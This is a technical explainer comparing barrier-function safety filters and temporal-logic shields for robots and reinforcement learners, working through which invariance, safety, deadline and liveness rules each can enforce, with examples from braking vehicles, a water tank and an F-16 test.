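# Barrier-function filters and temporal-logic shields: which specifications each can enforce

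## What invariance, safety, deadline and liveness properties say

A runtime filter is software that sits between a controller and the machine the controller steers. It checks each proposed command against a rule and passes it on or changes it. The two main kinds are barrier-function filters and shields. A barrier-function filter keeps continuous quantities, such as position and speed, inside a set by limiting how fast they may approach its edge. A shield works on a finite model of the system. It follows an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads events one at a time, and blocks any action after which nothing could prevent a violation. The two kinds differ in the rules they can enforce, and comparing them takes some vocabulary for rules. Most of that vocabulary comes from the theory of computer programs, where people had to work out what correctness means for a program that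 never stops.

The need for a filter is clearest in reinforcement learning, where a controller tries actions, collects rewards and shifts towards the actions that earn more. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* that trial and error can break a real machine, for instance by driving it into a wall. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) observed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* that researchers understood fairly well whether learning algorithms converge, but had paid far less attention to whether they behave correctly while learning. A filter enforces the rule while the learner pursues reward.

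A trajectory is the system's state over time, such as a mobile robot's position at every moment. Sampling the trajectory and keeping only a few labels at each sample ("at the station", "in the forbidden zone") gives a trace, which is a sequence of labels. A specification is a rule that determines which trajectories or traces are allowed. It does not measure how good an allowed trajectory is.

### One robot and five rules

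The example used throughout is a robot that moves in the plane and starts at the origin. Station A is a disc of radius 5 centred at (10, 0), so the robot starts 5 units from its edge. This set-up and rule R3 below come from *Control Barrier Functions for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* by Lindemann and Dimarogonas. The workspace also has a zone B, which does not overlap A or contain the origin.

- R1: stay in the workspace.
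- R2: do not enter zone B until A has had a visit.
- R3: be in A at some time between 5 and 15 seconds.
- R4: be in A at least once in every 90 seconds.
- R5: return to A infinitely often, with no time bound.

R1 is an invariance property, which requires the system to be in a given set of states at every moment. Checking it at any moment therefore takes only the current state. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank whose level should never fall below 1 litre. Barrier functions suit rules like this because they are designed to make a set forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts in the set never leaves it.

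R2 is different because the robot's current position is not enough to tell whether it has broken the rule. A robot in the middle of zone B may or may not have visited A beforehand. R2 belongs to the wider class of safety properties. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the definition still in use. A property P is a safety property if every execution that violates P has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation could satisfy P. In other words, a "bad thing" happens at an identifiable point, and nothing later can repair it. For R2, the bad thing is the robot's first step into B without having visited A.

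Every invariance property is a safety property, because once the system leaves the set, nothing it does later can undo the violation. But some safety properties are not invariance properties. Waga and colleagues describe a 100-litre tank whose controller must keep the level away from empty and full, which is an invariance property. To protect the hardware, the controller must also leave at least three time steps between valve changes, and you can't tell from the level and valve position alone whether a change now would come too soon. Learn TLA+'s *Temporal Properties* gives a simpler example, the requirement that at least one server never goes offline. With two servers, this requirement is broken if server 1 goes down and comes back and server 2 then goes down, even though some server was up at every moment and no single state was bad. For learning, Alshiekh and colleagues enforce the safety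 fragment of temporal logic, which they describe as "more general" than the notion that exploration is safe if it never visits an undesirable state.

Adding memory can turn a safety property back into an invariance property. Suppose the robot's state includes an extra bit that is set when the robot reaches A. R2 then becomes "never be in B while the bit is still unset", which is an invariance property of the enlarged state. This enlarged state is called the product state, and it combines the physical state with the relevant part of the past. Shields depend on the product state. A barrier that depends on position alone cannot distinguish whether the robot has already reached A.

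### Rules that no finite record can break

A robot that has stayed away from A for a year has not violated R5, because it could come back tomorrow and keep coming back. R5 is therefore a liveness property, which Alpern and Schneider define as one where every finite stretch of behaviour has some continuation that satisfies it. Their examples from programming are termination, the guarantee that every request eventually gets an answer, and the guarantee that a process makes progress infinitely often. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) explains that a finite record can always expose a violation of a safety property but never a violation of a liveness property.

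Safety includes every invariance property, but liveness does not include safety. The only property that is both a safety and a liveness property is the trivial one that allows every behavior. Many properties are neither. For example, "stay out of B until you reach A, and do reach A" combines a safety part, which forbids entering B before A, with a liveness part, which requires reaching A eventually.

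Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let S contain every execution whose finite openings each have some continuation in P. S is a safety property that contains P. Let L contain every execution except those in S but not in P. The intersection of S and L is then exactly P. To see that L is a liveness property, take any finite opening. If it has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, all its continuations lie outside S and are therefore in L. A filter can thus detect violations of the safety part of a mixed rule from a finite opening, but not violations of the liveness part.

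### Why a deadline turns progress into safety

Safety is usually summarized as "nothing bad ever happens" and liveness as "something good eventually happens". A system can satisfy some safety properties by doing nothing, but others require progress. Lamport notes in *Liveness* that if no process ever enters the protected part of a program's code, two processes are trivially never there together. A robot that never moves from the origin likewise satisfies R1 and R2, but it breaks R3 after 15 seconds and R4 after 90. R3 and R4 are still safety properties because a finite record can prove a violation. Once 15 seconds have passed without a visit, for example, the record up to that point proves that the robot broke R3, and no later visit can change that.

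Alpern and Schneider wrote that a safety property can never require something to happen sometime, but their executions have no clock. Henzinger's *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (1992) addresses the apparent conflict with deadline properties. A requirement that a response come eventually is a classic liveness property, whereas a requirement that it come within a fixed time behaves in many ways like safety, because time can be relied on to move forward even if the robot makes no progress. If a model allowed infinitely many steps before the 15th second, the violation might never show, but sampling at a fixed rate rules that out. Properties like R3 and R4 are called bounded-time properties here.

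A deadline can be restated as a rule about the past. R4 requires that, from any moment, a visit follows within 90 seconds. Equivalently, from the 90th second on, the time since the last visit must never exceed 90 seconds. Checking this requires no memory beyond a timer. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), a software library for checking such rules while a system runs, uses this translation systematically. For a rule that a grant must follow a request within 5 time units, its monitor waits 5 units and then checks whether a request made 5 units ago has since been granted. R5 has no such translation, because no waiting time is long enough.

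R4 is also stricter than R5. A robot that always obeys R4 must obey R5, but a robot that returns after one minute, then two, then three, and so on, obeys R5 and eventually exceeds any fixed time limit.

A filter usually has to act before a violation shows. If the robot's top speed is 1 unit per second, it has to leave the origin by the 10th second to reach the edge of A by the 15th. If it is still at the origin at 11 seconds, it has not yet broken R3 but can no longer satisfy it. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. Every filter in the later sections therefore needs some model of how the system moves.

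### Two languages for rules

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes traces, which advance in discrete steps. Its formulas are built from labels that are true or false at each step, such as *a* for "the robot is in A" and *b* for "the robot is in B". LTL combines these with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), and adds four temporal operators. X φ holds if φ holds at the next step, G φ if φ holds now and at every later step, and F φ if φ holds now or at some later step. The "until" formula φ₁ U φ₂ holds if φ₂ holds now or at some later step, and φ₁ holds at every step before that one. R5 is then G F *a*, which means that at every step, the robot is in A then or later. R2 is (¬*b* U *a*) ∨ G ¬*b*. The second part is needed because ¬*b* U *a* alone requires a visit to A, and R2 does not.

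LTL cannot express time in seconds. With one sample per second, it can express R3 as a list of eleven alternatives, "in A five steps from now, or six steps from now" and so on up to fifteen, but the formula grows with the window and cannot constrain what happens between samples. Signal temporal logic (STL) avoids both problems. Maler and Ničković, who introduced it, took an existing real-time logic and added numerical conditions on continuous signals. One of their examples requires a signal *x* to stay below 6 in absolute value, and to drop below 1 within 600 time units of a trigger and remain there for at least 300.

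An STL condition has the form h(x) ≥ 0, where h is a function of the state. For station A, h(x) = 5 − ‖x − (10, 0)‖, which is positive inside the disc, zero on its edge and negative outside. The temporal operators have time windows, measured from the time t at which the formula is evaluated.

| Formula | Holds at time t if | Robustness ρ at time t |
|---|---|---|
| h(x) ≥ 0 | h(x(t)) ≥ 0 | h(x(t)) |
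| ¬φ | φ does not hold at t | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | both hold at t | the smaller of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | at least one holds at t | the larger of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| G[a,b] φ | φ holds at every time in [t+a, t+b] | the minimum of ρ(φ, ·) over that window |
| F[a,b] φ | φ holds at some time in [t+a, t+b] | the maximum of ρ(φ, ·) over that window |
| φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | φ₂ holds at some t₁ in [t+a, t+b], and φ₁ holds from t to t₁ | the maximum over t₁ of the smaller of ρ(φ₂, t₁) and the minimum of ρ(φ₁, ·) from t to t₁ |

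In the last row, φ₁ has to hold from t itself, not just from the start of the window. Lindemann and Dimarogonas require φ₁ to still hold at t₁, while Yamaguchi and colleagues let it stop holding at that instant.

Here are the five rules in these two languages, where W is the workspace and A is the condition of being in the disc.

| Rule | Formula | Class | A violation shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | G (x in W) | invariance | at the first moment outside W |
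| R2 | (¬*b* U *a*) ∨ G ¬*b* | safety, needs memory | on entering B too soon |
| R3 | F[5,15] A | safety, bounded time | at 15 s |
| R4 | G[0,∞) F[0,90] A | safety, bounded time | 90 s into a gap without a visit |
| R5 | G F *a* | liveness | never |

The right-hand column of the operator table defines robustness, a number that measures by how much a trajectory satisfies or violates a formula. Fainekos and Pappas proposed this many-valued semantics in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, for the real-time logic on which STL builds. The formula holds if the value is positive and fails if it is negative; zero is the borderline. Yamaguchi and colleagues illustrate robustness with two controller runs under the rule that a signal must never exceed 1.1. One run peaks just under the limit and scores +0.048, while the other exceeds it and scores −0.198.

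For R3, robustness is the largest value of h between 5 and 15 seconds. A robot whose closest approach to the centre of A in that window is 2 units scores +3, and one that gets no closer than 7 units scores −2. With a score of +3, R3 still holds if every point of the trajectory shifts by less than 3 units in any direction, which makes robustness attractive when the model of the robot is slightly wrong. The measure is crude in that a robot that reaches its closest point for an instant scores the same as one that stays there.

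### Guaranteeing a rule and permitting everything it allows

A claim that one filter is more expressive than another may be about either guarantees or permissiveness. A filter guarantees a rule if every trajectory under the filter satisfies it. Permissiveness is whether the filter leaves open every behaviour that the rule allows. A filter that ignores the learner and drives straight to A guarantees R3, but it forbids a detour that would still have arrived in time.

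The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) restates the classical result for safety properties on a finite model when the rule is to stay among safe states. If any strategy can enforce the rule, there is a single most permissive one. It needs no memory, and the time to compute it grows only with the number of states times the number of actions. Rules with memory, like R2, reduce to this case through the product state.

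Beyond safety, the two questions can have different answers. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz showed in *Permissive strategies* that there may be no winning strategy that allows all the behaviours of all the winning strategies. A two-state example in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, 2015) shows why. In the starting state the system can stay or move on, and the task is to move on eventually, so it succeeds if it stays any finite number of times and then moves. A filter that allows all of these behaviours must permit "stay" after any number of stays, so it also permits staying forever, which fails. To enforce the task, the filter must limit the number of stays, and any limit excludes some behaviours that would have succeeded.

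Wen and colleagues also measured how the filter affects a learner's reward. In a 4-by-4 grid, one robot had to avoid another and earned reward for standing diagonally next to it. With only the collision-avoidance rule, the learned values matched the theoretical optimum, which ranged from 7.29 to 10 depending on the position. They then added a liveness rule requiring the robot to visit two opposite corners infinitely often, provided that the other robot keeps visiting the other two. The rule set no limit on how long the robot could postpone those visits, so the achievable reward should hardly have changed. However, the learned values were lower because the filter excluded some winning strategies.

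One remedy is to replace R5 with R4. Wen and colleagues added a counter of moves since the last visit and required it to stay below a maximum, for which they used six different values. Each version is a safety rule and has a most permissive filter. However, the designer must choose a bound that the original rule did not contain.

A filter can still guarantee liveness if it need not permit every acceptable behaviour. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) built shields for all omega-regular properties, those that a finite automaton can recognise over infinite traces, which include everything LTL can express. Their shields raise the probability of actions that make progress, and an operator can tune the size of this increase while the system runs. They use strategy templates, which compactly describe infinitely many winning strategies. A template can still omit some winning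 strategies. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) gives small games where this happens, including one with a goal that the player must reach infinitely often.

For barrier functions, permissiveness is already an issue with R1, because the designer chooses the set that the filter protects, and a set smaller than necessary excludes harmless behaviour. Guarantees are also harder to obtain. *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (Das, Choudhury and Jagtap, 2025) describes earlier barrier methods as limited to a fragment of STL and weak on formulas that nest temporal operators. *An Operator-Based Approach to STL* (Rousseas and Dimarogonas, 2026) reports a similar limit across STL control methods generally, most of which handle at most one level of nesting. R4 needs one level because it has an F inside a G.

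## How a barrier-function filter keeps a system inside a fixed set

To enforce a rule like R1, which keeps the robot in its workspace, a barrier-function filter needs a model of how the system moves, usually of the form

x' = f(x) + g(x)u

where x is the state, x' is its rate of change and u is the input, such as a force or a velocity command. The term f(x) is the motion that happens without any input, and g(x) is how strongly each input pushes each part of the state. Engineers call such a model control-affine, and many vehicles and robots fit it. If the example robot obeys velocity commands directly, f is zero and the model is simply x' = u.

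As with station A, a function h describes the set to protect. Its value, the robot's margin, is zero on the edge of the set and negative outside. By the chain rule, the margin changes at the rate h' = ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u, so the filter can use the model to compute how fast the margin would change under any proposed input u.

Nagumo proved in 1942 that a system never leaves such a set exactly when h' ≥ 0 at every point of the edge, provided that the gradient of h is not zero there. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, built a simple filter on this theorem, which passes every command until the state reaches the edge and then switches to a safe controller. In their simulation of an inverted pendulum, the filter kept the pendulum within its limits, but the motor torque jumped back and forth at the edge. Requiring h' ≥ 0 everywhere would avoid the sudden switch,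 but the margin could then never shrink, and a robot in the middle of a room could not move towards any wall. The modern condition, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) survey in *Control Barrier Functions*, lies between the two:

h' ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an extended class-K function, meaning it is continuous, strictly increasing and zero at zero. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh with γ > 0. A large margin can shrink quickly and a small one only slowly, and at the edge of the set the margin cannot shrink at all.

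This condition keeps the system in the set. When α(h) = γh, the derivative of e^(γt)h is e^(γt)(h' + γh), which the condition makes non-negative, so e^(γt)h never falls below its initial value h(0). Therefore h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), and a system that starts with h(0) ≥ 0 keeps h(t) ≥ 0 forever. For any other reasonably smooth α, the proof compares h with a quantity z that starts at h(0) and shrinks as fast as the condition allows, so that z' = −α(z). Since z stops changing if it reaches zero, it never becomes negative, and h never falls below z.

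### Finding the nearest acceptable input

Because u enters h' linearly, the condition is one linear inequality in u at each moment. The filter picks the input closest to the proposed one that satisfies it:

minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

This is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve many times a second. If the proposed input satisfies the inequality, the filter does not change it.

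Suppose one wall of the robot's workspace is the line x₁ = 20, so h = 20 − x₁ and h' = −u₁. With γ = 0.5, the condition becomes u₁ ≤ 0.5(20 − x₁). Two units from the wall, the robot may approach it at no more than 1 unit per second. If the learner proposes the velocity (3, 2) there, the filter replaces it with (1, 2), which slows the approach but leaves the motion along the wall unchanged.

Because real inputs have limits, the inequality may have no solution. When a general-purpose solver finds none, it can be unclear whether none exists or the solver failed. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives an exact test for one barrier and separate limits on each input. The test sets every input to whichever of its limits raises h the most and checks whether that satisfies the inequality. If a solution exists,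 the paper's method finds the best input in at most 2n steps for n inputs, or n steps if the proposed input is within the limits.

The function h counts as a control barrier function only if, at every state in the set, some available input satisfies the condition. Ames and colleagues also give a converse for closed and bounded sets where h has a non-zero gradient on the edge. If some controller can keep the system inside such a set, then h satisfies the barrier condition on that set for some α. The barrier method therefore works for every set of this kind that can be protected, and the difficulty is finding such a set.

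### Braking before a wall

The robot above could change its velocity instantly. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) starts from the same assumption but notes that it is unrealistic, since commands to a mechanical system are typically forces or accelerations. A vehicle that controls its acceleration u is one example. It is at position p with speed v, heading for a wall at p = 10 metres, and can brake at no more than 1 m/s².

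The distance to the wall, h = 10 − p, does not work as a barrier function here. Its derivative, −v, does not contain u, so the filter cannot change it by choosing u. A vehicle 10 centimetres from the wall at 3 m/s has a positive h but needs 4.5 metres to stop.

Subtracting the stopping distance v²/2 solves the problem:

h = 10 − p − v²/2, for v ≥ 0

Now h' = −v − vu = −v(1 + u). Full braking, u = −1, makes h' zero, so an acceptable input exists everywhere in the set. With γ = 1, the condition for a moving vehicle is u ≤ h/v − 1. The table shows the effect of this condition at p = 4, where the wall is 6 metres away.

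| Speed | Stopping distance | h | What the filter requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 2 m | 4 | nothing; even u = 1 is allowed |
| 3 m/s | 4.5 m | 1.5 | braking at 0.5 m/s² or more |
| 4 m/s | 8 m | −2 | braking at 1.5 m/s², which is impossible |

At 4 m/s, the vehicle hits the wall at 2 m/s even with full braking. If the vehicle is moving away from the wall, it needs no braking, and the v² term drops out. *Least Restrictive Hyperplane Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses the same kind of braking term for robots that avoid moving obstacles.

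Another remedy is to keep h = 10 − p and put a condition on its second derivative, which does contain u. Ames and colleagues describe a general version, the exponential control barrier function. For the vehicle, it limits the speed to v ≤ k(10 − p) for some constant k and uses the acceleration to enforce that limit. A vehicle that follows the limit exactly must brake at kv, so with maximum braking of 1 m/s² and positions from 0 to 10, k can be at most about 0.32. At p = 4 this allows only 1.9 m/s, whereas the stopping-distance barrier allows almost 3.5 m/s. Both sets are safe, but the smaller one excludes many speeds from which the vehicle could still stop in time.

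The quadratic program uses only the present rate of change, so the set itself must account for future motion. Ames and colleagues construct such a set by choosing an evasive manoeuvre, simulating it from the current state, and defining h as the smallest margin along the way. If the manoeuvre is full braking and the margin is the distance to the wall, the smallest margin occurs where the vehicle stops, so h is exactly 10 − p − v²/2.

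A closed formula like this is rarely available. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from optimal control, can compute the largest set that any controller could protect, but it usually requires a grid over the whole state space. Wabersich and colleagues used a grid of 101 by 201 points for their pendulum, and the computation took about a minute on a laptop. With 100 points per variable, a model with eight variables would need 10¹⁶ points. Their hand-designed barrier needed no grid and gave a smooth torque, but it protected a notably smaller set. They call finding barriers under input limits an open research question, and *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) still calls checking a proposed barrier "notoriously challenging" when input limits are tight.

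### Letting a backup manoeuvre define the set

Backup-policy filters define the large safe set implicitly. The designer supplies a small set that is known to be safe, such as "stationary in front of the wall", and a backup controller that keeps the system in it, such as "brake fully". A state belongs to the larger, implicit set if running the backup controller from that state for T seconds breaks no limit and ends in the small set. The filter checks this by simulating the backup manoeuvre from the current state. A short horizon T can exclude safe states. For example, a vehicle that brakes at 1 m/s² can stop within T = 2 seconds only from speeds up to 2 m/s, so the state p = 4, v = 3 falls outside the implicit set even though the vehicle could stop before the wall.

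Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar (2025), in *Braking within Barriers*, used this method in simulation for a car whose left and right wheels have different grip. Braking as hard as possible can make such a car spin, while braking equally on both sides lengthens the stopping distance. Their filter limits the spin instead of eliminating it, so the car can still stop within a short distance. Chun, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability*, start from a given backup set and compute a larger one, together with its controller. They replace the grid with an optimisation problem that requires certain polynomials to be sums of squares, and therefore never negative. Their method requires a polynomial model or a polynomial approximation of one.

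The method also works on a full-size aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) put such a filter on a modified F-16 with a human pilot in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. The filter used a model with eight variables, and its backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. It mixed the pilot's command with the backup command, giving the backup more weight as the margin shrank, instead of solving a quadratic program. The aircraft completed all 14 test points in September 2024, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits.

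Such filters give the proposed controller more or less freedom depending on when they test the backup manoeuvre. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them. A backup control barrier function (backup CBF) uses the implicit set just described and corrects the input with a quadratic program. Model predictive shielding, which uses no automaton despite its name, checks whether the system could follow the proposed controller for one update interval and then safely switch to the backup. If not, it switches immediately. The gatekeeper filter makes the same check for many switching times and lets the proposed controller continue if any of them works.

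Kim and colleagues first tested the filters on a robot that had to avoid a disc while moving at 2 m/s, with acceleration limited to 0.5 m/s² along each axis. The proposed controller steered to a line above the disc and the backup to a line below it. For comparison, they computed the largest protectable set with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Backup CBF and model predictive shielding rejected many states from which switching to the backup immediately or early was unsafe but switching later would have been safe. Gatekeeper accepted these states. They also proved that gatekeeper accepts the proposed controller wherever model predictive shielding does, and throughout the interior of the region where backup CBF does.

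They then ran two tasks and averaged the results of each over five trials. In one, a robot had to travel down a hallway to a goal and could hide in a side pocket from a faster obstacle that filled the hallway. In the other, a car drove along a clear motorway lane with traffic in the next lane.

| Filter | Proposed controller kept, hallway | Reached the goal | Proposed controller kept, motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
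| Backup CBF | 28.8% | no | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 100% |

In the hallway, the two more cautious filters kept sending the robot back to the pocket, so it never broke the safety rule but never finished the task either. Gatekeeper's advantage depends on how far ahead it searches, and with a short horizon it behaves almost like model predictive shielding. All three filters depend on the quality of the backup controller.

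### What a fixed set guarantees for R1 to R5

The invariance proof covers every future instant, not just sampled ones. Given a valid h, it also doesn't require dividing the state space into cells. However, a computer updates the input only at intervals, and Gacsi and colleagues note that backup filters usually check the simulated manoeuvre at a finite number of instants, which may weaken the guarantee. The proof also applies only to the model, which the real system may not match exactly. On the F-16, the measured g-load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft lagged behind the command. Models learned from data add further error.

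With these reservations, a fixed barrier enforces R1. If the robot follows velocity commands, the protected set can be the whole workspace. If it has to brake, the set must exclude states in which it is moving too fast to stop before the edge.

A barrier on position can guarantee R2 by keeping the robot out of zone B permanently. However, it also prevents the robot from entering B after visiting A, because position alone does not record the visit.

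The filter also doesn't stop the robot from breaking R3, R4 and R5 by standing still at the origin. While the robot stands still, h is constant, and h' = 0 satisfies the condition for any set that contains the origin.

A filter can even stop a robot on its way to a goal. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) simulates a controller that steers a robot past a round obstacle towards a goal. From some starting points, the filtered robot stopped at the obstacle's edge and stayed there. Training the controller removed this trap in the simulation, but according to the theory, linear controllers still have at least one point where the robot can get stuck, although a small push frees it. Ames and colleagues add a condition for progress to the quadratic program, but they let the program relax it whenever it conflicts with the barrier, so the program guarantees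 safety but not that the robot will reach its goal.

A fixed barrier can force the robot to reach A if the robot starts outside the protected set. The inequality h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt) also holds when h(0) is negative, and the lower bound then rises towards zero, which forces the system towards the set. For example, if the protected set is a disc of radius 4 at the centre of A, h starts at −6 and equals −1 at the edge of A. With γ = 0.12, h is above −1 by the 15th second, so the robot is in A and R3 holds. The robot then stays in A, which also satisfies R4 and R5.

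This method is more restrictive than R3. The robot must set off immediately at 0.72 units per second, although R3 would let it wait until the 10th second and then travel at its top speed of 1. Once it reaches A, it must stay there. If a second station elsewhere also needed a visit every 90 seconds, this method would fail, because the robot cannot stay in both.

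## How a shield enforces an automaton by remembering the past

A barrier on position can guarantee R2 only by closing zone B permanently. A shield can open B once the robot has been to A, because an automaton runs alongside the robot and records the visit. Alshiekh and colleagues' method computes in advance which actions are acceptable for every combination of the robot's physical situation and what the automaton has recorded, so at run time the shield only has to look them up.

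### From a formula to a table of allowed actions

The designer starts with a safety automaton, whose states serve as the memory. One state is bad, and the automaton enters it exactly when the trace has violated the rule. Known algorithms test whether an LTL formula is a safety property and, if it is, translate it into such an automaton. R2 needs two states besides the bad one, "A not yet visited" and "A visited". Visiting A moves the automaton permanently to "A visited", and entering B before that moves it to the bad state.

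The designer also needs an abstraction, a finite model that lists what could happen after each action. It can leave out probabilities, but it must include everything the real system can do.

A robot moves along a row of five cells, where cell 1 is station A and cell 5 is zone B. It starts in cell 2, and at each step it can move left, move right or stay, except in cell 4, which is a ramp. From there it slides into B whatever it does. Pairing the cells with the memory of whether A has been visited gives eight product states that can occur without a violation: cells 2, 3 and 4 with A not yet visited, and all five cells with A visited.

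The next step treats the rule as a game. A player called the system picks actions, and a player called the environment picks what happens next from the outcomes that the abstraction allows. The system wins if the automaton never enters its bad state. The winning region is the set of product states from which the system can win against every choice of the environment. An algorithm finds it by repeatedly removing losing states:

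W₀ = all product states whose memory is not bad

Wₖ₊₁ = the states in Wₖ with at least one action after which every possible next state is in Wₖ

In the row of cells, the first round removes the state where the robot is on the ramp and has not yet visited A, because every action there leads to B too soon. The second round removes nothing, because a robot in cell 3 can still stay or go left, so the algorithm stops. It always stops eventually because there are only finitely many states to remove. The shield allows an action if every possible next state is in the remaining region.

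| Cell | Allowed if A not yet visited | Allowed if A visited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (station A) | cannot occur | everything |
| 2 (start) | everything | everything |
| 3 | left, stay | everything |
| 4 (ramp) | nothing; the state is losing | everything |
| 5 (zone B) | nothing; R2 is already broken | everything |

In cell 3, the shield blocks "right" two steps before the violation would occur, but only if the robot has not visited A.

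A designer can connect this table to a learner in two ways. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the learner choose any action and replaces it if it is not on the list. The learner can also submit several actions in order of preference, and the shield takes the first acceptable one. When Alshiekh and colleagues tried this on a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, only the learner that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the optimal path.

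Alshiekh and colleagues proved that these shields are correct and interfere minimally. The shields are correct because every state in the winning region has an allowed action, and every allowed action leads back into the region, so the automaton never enters its bad state. To prove minimal interference, they construct, for each blocked action, an environment that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far, in which the action creates a real chance of a violation whatever the learner does next. Both proofs rely on the abstraction. If the real system does something that the abstraction rules out, the game counts this as a win for the system, and the guarantees no longer hold.

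### Counting steps

An automaton can also count time steps. Alshiekh and colleagues built a shield for the 100-litre water tank whose valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. With one step per second, the automaton uses six memory states to record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been so for one, two, or at least three steps. Changing the setting after only one or two steps leads to the bad state.

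The repeated removal works out when opening the valve is safe, so the designer does not have to. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. If the valve opens at level L, the level three seconds later could be L + 6, so the shield blocks opening it above 93 litres. Closing the valve stops the inflow for at least three seconds, during which 3 litres could drain, so the shield blocks closing it below 4 litres. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

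R4 works the same way, with a counter for the time since the last visit to A. If the robot takes one step per second and has been away for 60 steps, its state is in the winning region only if it can get back to A within 30 more steps. The shield blocks any move that would take the robot too far away to return in time.

### Why a shield is an invariance filter with memory

One extra bit was enough to turn R2 into an invariance property. The same works for every rule that has a safety automaton, and the proof is short. Let x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on be the physical states, let ℓ(x) be the label of state x, and let δ be the automaton's transition rule. The memory after step i is

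qᵢ = δ(qᵢ₋₁, ℓ(xᵢ))

where q₋₁ is the starting memory. Let zᵢ = (xᵢ, qᵢ) be the product state, and let Z be the set of all product states whose memory is not bad. By the definition of a safety automaton, the trajectory violates the rule exactly when some qᵢ is bad, which means exactly when z leaves Z. The trajectory therefore satisfies the rule if and only if z stays in Z forever.

The product state also behaves like an ordinary state, because the next x depends only on the current x, the input and any disturbance, and the next q depends only on the current q and the next x. The winning region is the largest part of Z in which the system can stay, and the shield permits an input exactly when that input is sure to keep z there.

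Like the shield, a barrier-function filter confines the state to a set that some controller can keep it from leaving. The filter describes this set with a function h, whereas the shield stores it as a list of cells. Memory can be added to the filter's state too, but the memory jumps when the robot reaches A, and a condition on the rate of change of h does not cover jumps. Methods that combine barriers with automata, covered later, have to handle those jumps separately.

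The product state also matters to the learner, because the shield may replace an action in a given cell on one visit and allow it on the next, depending on its memory. In their convergence argument, Alshiekh and colleagues therefore assume in general that the learner sees the shield's state as well as the physical state.

### Two robots in the same place with different pasts

A memoryless set that moves with time could not enforce R2 without forbidding behaviour that the rule allows.

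Suppose zone B is a disc of radius 2 centred at (0, 10), and the robot's top speed is 1 unit per second. Robot 1 drives to the edge of A at (5, 0), arriving after 5 seconds, then reaches (0, 7) at 14 seconds and enters B at 15 seconds. Robot 2 waits at the origin, then drives straight up, also reaching (0, 7) at 14 seconds, and turns back. Both robots obey R2.

A third robot could copy robot 2 until 14 seconds and robot 1 after that. It would enter B without having been to A, which breaks R2. But at every moment it would be where robot 1 or robot 2 was at that same moment, so any moving set C(t) that contains both compliant trajectories also contains the third. A filter that protects C(t) would therefore allow it.

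This argument applies to any filter, with or without a set, that decides from the current state, the time and the proposed input, because the third robot matches an allowed trajectory in all three. Such a filter can guarantee R2 only by forbidding something that R2 allows. If the state includes velocity, the two robots must also meet at the same velocity, which is possible.

A moving set can still guarantee R2, but it replaces the rule about order with a timetable. For example, it could force the robot to be in A by the 10th second and allow it into B afterwards.

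Deadlines cause the same problem. Suppose robot 1 touches A at exactly 5 seconds, which satisfies R3, and is back at the origin at 10 seconds, while robot 2 has never left. Robot 2 must now set off at full speed, but robot 1 is free to do anything. A filter that uses only position and time has to send both robots or neither. If it sends both, it restricts robot 1 unnecessarily, and if it sends neither, robot 2 can miss the deadline. The filter can distinguish the robots if it keeps one bit of memory recording whether a robot has already satisfied R3.

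### What the finite model costs

A shield for a continuous system needs a finite abstraction of the system, usually a grid. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) built one for a wheeled robot with three state variables, two for position and one for heading, in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*. For each cell and input, their abstraction includes every cell the robot could reach, allowing for disturbances.

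Including too many outcomes preserves the guarantee but makes the shield less permissive. A harmless state may fall outside the winning region just because it shares a cell with a dangerous one. The method can also fail to find a controller when one exists. Corsi and colleagues argue that a method with a firm guarantee cannot avoid this, because temporal-logic control of nonlinear systems is undecidable in general. The resulting shield is the most permissive one for the grid, but a more permissive one may exist for the robot.

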